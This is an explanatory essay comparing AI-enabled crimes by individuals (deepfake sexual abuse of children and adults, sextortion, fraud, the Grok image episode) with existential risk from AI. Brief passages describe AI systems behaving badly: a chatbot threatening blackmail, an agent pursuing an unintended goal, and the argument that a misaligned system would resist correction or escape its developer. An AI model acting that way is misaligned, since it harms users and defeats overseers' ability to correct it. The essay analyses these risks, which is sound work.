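# Sexual abuse and other crimes committed with AI by individuals, and how they compare with existential risk

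## Crimes committed with AI and the meaning of existential risk

Individuals use artificial intelligence (AI) to make sexual images of real people, blackmail, defraud and break into computers. Some researchers who build and study AI warn that more advanced systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Addressing both dangers requires money, laws and engineers' time, and people who work on AI disagree about which should come first and whether it is necessary to choose.

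In the autumn of 2025, AI-generated nude images of a 13-year-old girl and her friends spread among pupils at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. The girls asked a guidance counselor for help and then a sheriff's deputy assigned to the school, but the images kept circulating, according to AP's *Boys at Her School Shared AI-Generated, Nude Images of Her* (2025). The principal doubted that the images existed, according to Fortune (2025). On the school bus that afternoon, a classmate was showing one of the images to a friend. The girl attacked a boy, and the school removed her for more than ten weeks. The sheriff's department charged two boys accused of sharing the images and did not charge her.

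The other danger, existential risk, has not yet harmed anyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes scenarios of "loss of control", in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find such scenarios implausible. The review, which used evidence published before December 2025, found early signs of the abilities AI would need for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. AI has advanced a good deal in the year since. People who worry about loss of control argue that society cannot wait for a first case before acting, because recovery may be impossible.

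### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. The images in Thibodaux are an example, whatever the boys understood about the damage they were doing. AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety, compares AI to fire, which an arsonist can use to burn down a village but which can also burn down a city by accident.

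An AI accident can result from an ordinary engineering mistake or from misalignment, and the difference matters for the argument about extinction. An AI system running a power grid makes an ordinary mistake if it burns out a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems by rewarding good results, rather than writing out their goals line by line, and what a system learns may differ from what they had in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

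A blackmail threat written by AI can be misuse or misalignment, depending on whether a person intended it. A man who uses AI to fabricate a sexual picture and threatens to publish it is misusing the system. An early version of one leading chatbot produced threats to blackmail, hack and ruin a user, though as far as anyone knows, no person wanted it to. Bengio and colleagues class that as misalignment.

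*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who has the bad intent, because the remedies differ. A developer guards against malicious users by restricting access to dangerous abilities and watching for attempts to reach them. It guards against a misaligned system by trying to train it better, and by limiting what the system can access in case the training fails. The two risks can also occur together, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape its developer's computers.

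Their definition of misuse covers only harm "against the intent of the developer", which makes it too narrow for crimes against individuals. It suits a large company thinking about its own products, but it leaves out applications built for abuse, where the developer and the offender want the same thing. Nudification applications, which use AI to remove or alter the clothing in an ordinary picture of a real person, are an example. The broader definition includes them because it depends only on the person doing the harm.

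### What individuals do with AI

Sexual abuse is the best-known of these crimes. Offenders alter ordinary photographs or generate new images, and the law and the literature use different terms depending on whether the victim is a child or an adult. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image, video or other record depicting the sexual abuse of a child. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without their consent. Both terms cover real and AI-generated material.

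The other crimes on the list are also old offences with a new tool:

- Extortionists threaten to publish fabricated images unless the victim hands over money, secrets or real nude pictures; where the images are sexual, real or fabricated, the usual word is sextortion.
- Fraudsters imitate the voice or face of an executive or a relative to get a payment, and some companies have lost millions this way.
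- Hackers use AI to find flaws in software and to write malicious code.
- Stalkers and abusive partners can use fabricated pictures to frighten or humiliate one particular person, and Bengio and colleagues note that sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people) already figure in partner abuse.
- People planning violence can look to AI for information; in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

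Little is known about how common most of these crimes are. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on AI-made content in crime comes mainly from databases of reported incidents, and victims of fraud and abuse often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

### Hosted services and open-weight models

The options for stopping an offender depend a great deal on where the AI model runs. A model is a computer program that has learned from examples. During training, software passes very large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its output. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a suitable computer can run it.

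With a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's machines, and users send requests through a website, application or programming interface. Because each request passes through the company's computers, the company can refuse it, check the output before the user sees it, close the account, and correct a fault for all users at once. Users sometimes get round these controls, but the company is in a position to notice misuse.

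An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer being able to see what they do with it. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning it, which is further training that adapts a general model to a narrower purpose. The developer also cannot take the model back. Websites that distribute models can delete a harmful version, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but a determined user can find another copy. The online guide says that pornographic deepfakes often come from fine-tuned open-weight models.

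Publishing weights is not necessarily a mistake, because open models let researchers inspect how a system works, let a hospital or law firm keep confidential data on its own computers, and let people adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect. The policy question is hard because these benefits come from the same freedom that the offender uses.

A US lawsuit involves companies on both sides of this divide. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reported in July 2026 that new plaintiffs had joined a case against SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, and Stability AI. They allege that the companies' tools were used to make sexually explicit images of them as children. SpaceXAI runs the chatbot Grok as a hosted service, while Stability AI is best known for image models with open weights. A hosted provider can search its records of users'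 requests, but a developer receives no such records when someone runs its model on their own laptop.

### Uplift

A criminal's use of AI does not show that AI made the crime possible. Uplift is the ability AI gives an offender beyond what other available tools already provide. For example, people could forge nude pictures with image-editing software for decades, but it took time and some skill. Craig Webre, the sheriff in the Louisiana case, told reporters that altering images is not new, but that AI has opened it to people with little or no training (Education Week, 2025).

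Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of the person with AI) ÷ (performance of the person without AI)

If a skilled editor can produce two convincing forgeries in an evening with ordinary software and ten with AI, the uplift is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. For a schoolboy who could produce none before and can now produce one, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that the system has given somebody an entirely new ability.

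To make the comparison fair, the group without AI in the recommended experiments keeps its search engines, documents and other common tools, since a real offender would have them too. A further test has the AI attempt the task alone, which shows whether the person contributed anything. Much safety testing includes neither comparison. Testers try to get a harmful answer from a model and stop when they succeed, so they don't learn whether a person could have found the same information with an ordinary web search, or could have used it.

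Even a well-measured ratio leaves out how bad the harm is. The schoolboy with his first forged picture and a novice who could suddenly synthesise a dangerous virus would both have an infinite ratio. Uplift therefore helps to establish how much of a crime to attribute to AI, but it is not enough by itself to establish which crime deserves attention first. Governments and companies sometimes judge an open-weight release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can increase risk greatly even if each one adds little.

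The word "uplift" can mislead. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study human performance use it for any improvement from access to AI, including benign ones, while safety researchers usually mean an ability that creates or increases a risk.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The second case includes futures in which people survive but can never recover, such as a lasting global tyranny or a world in which machines hold all the power. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or damage that falls short of ending humanity's prospects, although laws set their own thresholds. The gap between the two is wide. The Black Death killed some 200 million people, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic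 AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), and humanity recovered.

Few people in the debate keep to these definitions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reviewed writing from both camps and found "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" used interchangeably. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without signalling the shifts, and Aidan Gomez uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" for the same thing. Among those who are worried, Yoshua Bengio did much the same in a 2023 article.

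Swoboda and colleagues make the same complaint about Hendrycks and colleagues, which seems a little harsh. The introduction to that overview defines existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. But it doesn't firmly separate them from smaller catastrophes, so terrorism that kills dozens of people appears under the same heading as human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues solve this by reserving "existential" for extinction. That makes the boundary clear, but it excludes the scenario in which humans survive without any power over their future, which is a large part of what people fear from loss of control.

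Politicians have also used "existential" to describe harm to one person. In a speech in London in November 2023, the American vice president Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.) This is hard to dispute as a claim about how much one person can suffer, but philosophers use the term for risks to humanity's survival, and her example does not bear on how likely humanity is to survive.

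When people use terms like "existential risk" loosely, they count evidence that AI could help with a chemical attack as evidence that it could cause human extinction. Good reasons to doubt extinction can then seem to rule out the chemical attack as well.

### Two routes to disaster

Discussions of how AI might end humanity usually describe one of two scenarios, which Swoboda and colleagues distinguish. In one, people cause the disaster through accident or misuse, most plausibly with a biological weapon that AI helped them design or build. Such misuse is the same kind of act as the crimes individuals commit with AI, but with far more victims.

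The other route is misaligned AI. The argument is that it is hard to state exactly what we want from a powerful system, so it may end up with a goal that differs from ours. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to keep running, since it could achieve nothing if switched off. It would therefore resist correction, and it might succeed if it had become far more capable than people, perhaps by improving itself. Critics reject different steps of this argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

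So the cause of a harm and its scale are separate matters, as a few examples make plain.

| Cause | Harm to particular people | Harm to humanity as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Sexual images of a schoolgirl | A pandemic that someone engineers with AI |
| Misalignment | A chatbot that threatens its user | Loss of control over advanced AI |

Work to prevent misalignment can make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI system that reliably does what people want is more useful to someone who wants something terrible. They think many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle.

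### Where the disagreement lies

Some people, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, believe the harm AI is already doing to real people should take priority over disasters that may never happen. Others, including the people behind the online guide, put existential risk first because they believe superintelligent AI is close and matters more than anything else at stake. A third group, including Bengio, rejects the choice. He asks whether we should ignore future sea level rise because climate change already causes droughts.

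Gebru and Kaltheuner's side of the debate has mostly focused on bias, misinformation and privacy, so the case for putting sexual abuse and other crimes first needs separate evidence. Much of that case depends on uplift, the number of victims who would not have been victims without AI. The case for existential risk depends on how likely a disaster is by either route, and how soon. The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms can also be tested, as can whether the same safeguards and laws work against both a boy with a nudification app and a misaligned system. Evidence can narrow the disagreement on all these questions, but it cannot settle how to weigh a certain injury to a particular child against an uncertain danger to everybody.

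## How AI is used in sexual abuse

Most of the evidence on sexual abuse committed with AI comes from two organisations that receive reports of it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to remove it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house to which technology companies report suspected abuse. Both know much less about what offenders make and keep on their own computers.

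### Sexual images of children

Some AI-generated CSAM depicts a child who does not exist. Its makers are typically people with a sexual interest in children, and many share it on dark-web forums, which require software that hides users' identities. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), makers on these forums rarely sell openly but build a reputation among admirers, while sellers on the ordinary web advertise for customers.

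Making a photorealistic image of child sexual abuse used to require a real child or considerable technical skill, but image generators can now produce one from a written description. The first fully AI-generated videos that IWF analysts documented, in 2024, were jerky and easy to recognise as synthetic, but by 2025 realistic ones were common. AI videos are also more violent than other material. The IWF put 65 percent of those it identified in 2025 in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. Girls appear in almost all the AI images it assesses.

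Other offenders alter pictures of real children. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Strangers also make these images, sometimes to order. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson, who had turned everyday photographs of real children into abuse images. He sold some of the images and gave others away. An offender no longer needs an intimate picture of the child, or to have met them, because an ordinary photograph from social media is enough.

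Survivors of earlier abuse become victims again when offenders use the old images to make new ones. IWF analysts know one survivor, now in her twenties, as "Olivia". Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the pictures have circulated widely online. Offenders have since fine-tuned AI models on those pictures and offered the models as free downloads, so other people can generate scenes of her that never took place. One offender shared links to models of 128 different victims. People who traded such images used to be limited to those that already existed, but with AI they can make an unlimited number of new ones.

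### Nudification of classmates and adults

Nudification requires no technical knowledge, and many of the people who use it on children are children themselves. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had taken part in making or circulating the images. In South Korea the following year, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread fabricated images of people from more than 200 schools and universities. Over 80 percent of the people police arrested were teenagers.

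*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a US survey in which young people who had made such images gave arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying as reasons. The paper observes that a teenager's fantasy about a classmate, which would once have stayed private, can now become a file that other pupils share.

Adult victims are overwhelmingly women. In 2017, when the tools could only swap faces, users mostly put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Politicians became targets as well. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that researchers in 2024 found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Private people were harder to target when the tools needed many photographs of the same face. Now one photograph is enough, so a former partner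 or a colleague is as easy to depict as a film star.

### Sextortion and grooming

Sextortion with fabricated images is usually committed by strangers. Blackmailers used to need a real intimate picture, which they generally got by persuading the victim to send it. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send one and the offender fabricated a picture to threaten them with. Advising children never to send nude pictures is still sensible, but it no longer protects them fully.

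Only 11 percent of financial sextortion reports in which researchers could identify the offender's tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child, according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues. These figures date from 2024 and are the most detailed available. Offenders can also extort a child just by threatening to create such an image, since the child has good reason to believe the threat.

Grooming means winning a child's trust to abuse them. The offender is typically an adult posing as somebody else, and can use AI to create a face, a voice or a fake social media account. Offenders also show children fabricated images to make sexual behaviour seem normal. In June 2025, the IWF received its first reports of some chatbot services that simulate sexual conversations with a child. In some instances, these services have also given users guidance on grooming.

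There is less evidence on grooming than on images. In 2025 NCMEC received about 145,000 reports of people using AI on existing CSAM files, and just over 3,000 in a catch-all category that includes exploitation through chat. The gap may partly reflect how companies search, because known abuse images are much easier to detect than grooming in a conversation.

### From the developer to the victim's school

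Many of these images depend on a chain of people and companies, most of whom never deal with the victim. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain for open-weight models. A developer trains a general image or video model and publishes the weights. Model-sharing sites host the model for the public to download. Other people fine-tune it to produce sexual content, or the likeness of one person, and upload their version for others to modify again. App makers add a simple interface where a customer uploads a photograph. The resulting images and videos spread through social media, messaging groups and pornographic sites.

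Only a few developers make capable models, and a few sites distribute most of them, but there are many modifiers, apps and users. Kamachee and colleagues therefore regard developers and model-sharing sites as the bottlenecks. This is plausible, but the connection between these models and nudification apps is partly guesswork, because app operators do not disclose which models they use, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had traced it.

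The apps also depend on services unrelated to AI models. Search engines and advertisements bring them customers, app stores distribute them, and payment companies collect the fees. An audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Companies like these can seriously damage the trade by withdrawing their services. In May 2025, the best-known deepfake site, which had more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after a service provider cut it off.

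Early AI tools for forging sexual pictures were hard to use and unreliable. In 2022, diffusion models made such forgery easier and more reliable. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image that matches a written description. OpenAI released one, DALL-E 2, as a hosted service in April 2022, after filtering sexual content out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

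Stability AI released a model of similar power in August 2022, with open weights. Its training data contained pornography and some CSAM, and anyone who downloaded it could easily disable its safety filter. Early misuse mostly involved celebrities. In September, researchers released a technique for teaching a model a new face from a handful of photographs, and enthusiasts soon built interfaces that hid the technical steps. The process still required skill, but a few skilled people could now do the technical work once for everyone else.

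### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, X users could create and distribute an altered photograph of a real person in a single step. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had built its chatbot Grok into X, Elon Musk's social network. Users told Grok in a few words how to alter a photograph, and Grok posted the result in the public comments.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes edits that undressed children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes depicted physical harm to them. Women were the main targets. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* mentions celebrities and politicians among them, and notes that the edits were made from ordinary photographs people had posted online.

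Outside estimates of the volume differ:

- Bloomberg reported more than 6,700 undressed or sexually suggestive images an hour, from a researcher's count of what Grok's account posted on X over one day.
- Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's images and scaled up the result. It arrived at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children.

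Three million images in 11 days is an average of about 11,400 an hour, well above the supposed peak. The estimates therefore cannot all measure the same thing, and differing definitions of "sexualised" probably explain part of the gap. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. This is too firm, because the figure was scaled up from a sample and could be too high, and because a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM. Even the lowest estimate implies more than 160,000 images a day.

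Grok's safeguards were weak for a product of its size. According to Vergnolle, the Washington Post reported from internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. Plaintiffs in the US class action allege that xAI left out industry-standard protections. xAI had also deliberately allowed its video generator to produce sexual content, which is unusual among leading developers.

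X's first public response, at the start of January, was a warning from its safety account that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, but journalists soon found that people could still use the same model for free through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X. By 15 January X had announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of people into explicit images. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, called this a "welcome development", according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

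Those measures did not end the problem. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

Committed child abusers seem to have had little interest in Grok. In January 2026 IWF analysts saw someone on a dark-web forum share 16 images supposedly made with it, though they could not verify this. Three of the images met the UK's legal threshold for CSAM. Most forum users advised against Grok because the company hosting it might identify them. Fear of being traced probably deterred the most experienced offenders, but evidently not large numbers of ordinary X users, many of whom may not have thought of themselves as offenders.

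The official response has been slow. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, the British law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the company that built the generator. The investigation therefore covers only X, the network that spread the images.

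Ofcom narrowed the case further in October. It had evidence that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator then set aside the duties on content harmful to children to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM. As of 14 October, it had made no finding against X. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has opened its own investigation.

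The European Commission has not reached a decision either. It is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that existing law covered Grok, and that enforcing it would do more good than adding new rules such as the EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect at the beginning of December 2026. It is too early to know whether that is right, but the events of January do not suggest that X had too few legal duties.

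### Whether synthetic images harm a real child

Some people doubt that AI-generated CSAM deserves as much concern as a record of actual abuse. In 2018, before the current generators existed, the philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested that making and viewing such material may not be harmful in itself if no real child is involved. They suggested it might even prevent abuse, if some people who are attracted to children used it as a substitute. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this argument, and say that a version of it circulates inside technology companies, where some staff give synthetic material a lower priority.

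Much AI-generated CSAM falls outside the argument because it involves a real child, as in the well-documented cases of Olivia, the Spanish schoolgirls and the children whom strangers blackmailed. Training data can also connect generated images to real abuse. A researcher found links to CSAM in a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train widely available generators, and offenders fine-tune models on abuse images. These replies rest on evidence, but they do not apply to the case Moen and Sterri had in mind, which is an image that depicts no real child, made by a model that was not trained on abuse images.

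AI-generated images can also take up time that investigators need to help real children. When police find a realistic image, they have to work out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing. IWF analysts say they can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. Companies give little help with sorting. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent in reports had labelled about 11,000. Offenders have also discussed using AI to disguise people and places in recordings of real abuse. Neither the IWF nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues measure how long these problems delay rescues or how many children they affect.

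The normalisation claim, that synthetic material weakens people's inhibitions and leads some to seek out real images or real children, is much less certain. In a 2021 survey of people who used CSAM on the dark web, 37 percent of some 5,000 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. A later study found that people who viewed such material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact.

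These findings are alarming, but they concern CSAM in general and cannot show whether the viewing or the wish for contact came first. The 2021 survey's title, "Help us to help you", may have attracted people who were already worried about their own behaviour. In some studies of whole populations, by contrast, sexual offences tended to be lower where pornography, including CSAM, was easier to obtain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues fairly note that those studies are hard to interpret because they were not controlled experiments, but the same is true of the surveys that support their own view. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending.

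The IWF goes further and states that AI-generated CSAM fuels sexual interest in children and increases the risk of contact offending. The research it cites gives reason to suspect this but does not establish it. The IWF's statement that there is no evidence that synthetic material works as a substitute is better supported. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that anyone who calls the material harmless should have to prove it. This is a reasonable basis for policy, given what is at stake if the claim is wrong, but it does not show how the material affects the people who view it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also leave open the possibility that some carefully controlled synthetic material, with no connection to any real child, could help certain people avoid offending.

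### Effects on victims

A fabricated picture can hurt the person it shows much as a real one does. A girl who was 14 when classmates nudified her photograph said it carried "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo". Victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image. A child protection charity quoted in the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) says that children who contact the British helpline Childline about fabricated images are often frightened and ashamed and do not know where to turn. In the first half of 2026, more children used the helpline's removal service to report images they believed to be fake than in all of 2025.

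These accounts are consistent, but they come from people who sought help or spoke to reporters, and victims who were less affected may have done neither. One frequently cited figure comes from a US survey in which 84 percent of teenagers and young adults agreed that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures what young people in general believe, and most respondents were presumably not victims.

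Researchers know more about the harm from circulating images of real abuse. In a 2017 Canadian survey of survivors, nearly 70 percent said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 percent said they had been. New AI images of the same people can only add to that fear. A survivor whom the IWF calls Megan worries that altered versions could make it look as if she was enjoying the abuse.

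Sextortion has the most serious documented consequences. Its young victims commonly suffer shame, helplessness and suicidal thoughts, and researchers have linked it to self-harm and suicide in several cases. Most of that research concerns real images, but the findings seem likely to apply to fabricated ones too, because victims still fear that family and friends will see the picture and believe it.

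This abuse also harms people who have never been depicted. Girls told the Children's Commissioner for England that they had reduced their online presence to protect themselves. The Commissioner compared this to girls avoiding walking home alone at night. Ding and colleagues report that schools in Australia and South Korea have let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook.

Nobody yet knows whether AI-generated abuse images cause a distinct kind of trauma. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that seeing invented scenes of their own abuse might distort survivors' memories of what happened, which an unaltered recording would be less likely to do. The technology is too recent for anyone to have followed its first child victims far into adult life.

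## The case for putting present crimes first

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote the line to object to it, but other critics have continued to make arguments like the editorial's. These critics say that the harm is certain, that remedies exist, that the victims have a claim to justice, and that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction.

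### What critics count as present harm

Most of these critics are concerned mainly with harms other than sexual abuse or fraud. When a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, Timnit Gebru and three of her co-authors objected. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms from AI "real and present" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks that help people distinguish real media from synthetic. Watermarks are somewhat relevant to sexual deepfakes, but they do little to help the victim when viewers, such as a girl's classmates, already know the picture is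 fake.

Other critics have different lists:

- Melanie Mitchell, in a 2023 interview with Griffiths (2023), named disinformation, bias and economic disruption.
- Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, name surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effect on workers. They mention scammers who use AI to manipulate people, but only briefly.
- El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, names lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies.
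- The philosopher David Thorstad told Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that he worries about authoritarianism, but that poverty and disease are probably more pressing. Neither of those is mainly an AI problem.
- Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting* (2026), a commentary in a Pakistani newspaper, is about the sexualised images that Grok made. It tells readers to fear the present more than a future in which robots enslave people.

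So the critics agree that extinction should not come first, but they disagree about what should. A government that followed El Louadi's list might regulate computing power and do nothing about nudification apps. The case for putting sexual abuse and fraud first has to combine the critics' reasons with evidence from organisations that deal with victims, such as the IWF and NCMEC. In one respect those reasons suit these crimes better than the harms the critics had in mind, because bias is often hard to trace to a particular injury, whereas a nudified photograph has a victim and a maker. El Louadi's observable harms also include a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk".

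Every version of the case assumes that attention and money are scarce. Price and Connelly think it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Richards and colleagues answer that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers cannot study everything. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) also assumes scarcity, but concludes that policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent risks while still understanding the existential one. Any single budget is limited, but this does not show that talk of extinction has taken attention from abuse.

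### Certain harm and identifiable victims

One argument for putting present crimes first is that their harm is certain. People are suffering from AI-enabled crime now, and investigators can identify some of the victims. Nobody has yet suffered from an AI takeover, and perhaps nobody will. According to this argument, if there is not enough money or time for both, we should first prevent the harm we know about. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger that societies spend little on because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

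The obvious objection is that a harm that is certain can still matter less than a much larger one that is only possible. Price and Connelly argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggest that the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill eight billion people should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which they put at about one in 10 million.

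This comparison is rough, because one "flight" of AI could mean a new model, a year, or the whole development of the technology. But the objection does not depend on the exact figure. To set extinction aside, a critic has to show that it is very unlikely, not just that it is uncertain.

Richards and colleagues reply that people who reason this way are making Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. This is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad. Price and Connelly don't need that assumption, because eight billion deaths is an enormous but finite number.

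A better reply is that society can safely wait to address existential risk because it would see the danger coming. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before AI could operate without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each of these steps, which they call "checkpoints", would give people a chance to intervene. If they are right, putting present crimes first adds little risk, since governments could change their priorities later.

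The reply has two weaknesses. First, Yoshua Bengio told Griffiths that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparation takes time, citing the decades in which the world did little about climate change. Second, the checkpoints do not apply to an engineered pandemic, which would not require an automated economy. Melanie Mitchell considers a malicious person the only plausible route to an existential disaster, but she doubts that AI would give such a person a uniquely powerful weapon and thinks society has enough layers of protection to absorb the shock.

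El Louadi goes further and argues that none of the warning signs had appeared by November 2025. No AI system had kept improving itself without human help or shown strategic awareness of its own, and no one had observed misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to correct. People had come up with every major advance in AI design since 2023. El Louadi concludes that near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

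Some of this evidence was weak even then. El Louadi's chart of steady progress shows a line calculated from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes smooth improvement, rather than test results, so it could not have shown a sudden acceleration. El Louadi also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the test's maximum.

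The paper is also out of date. El Louadi accepted that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, and progress has since sped up. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so it is no longer safe to assume that people will supply every important idea. Sceptics can still say that no system has improved itself for long without human direction, but this is a narrower claim.

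Sceptics interpret recent misbehaviour differently. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport faults OpenAI for negligence over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and sees the attack as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Newport may be right about the likely scale of harm, which would strengthen the case for attending to computer crime. But this does not support El Louadi's distinction between observed and speculative harms, because small failures of control have now been observed.

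### Remedies that already exist

Thorstad makes the clearest case for starting with problems we know how to solve. He told Haimes that more than a million people, many of them children, die each year of preventable tropical diseases, and that the world knows what to do but does not want to pay for it. He contrasts saving a life for about $5,000 with paying high salaries to AI safety researchers whose work may achieve nothing.

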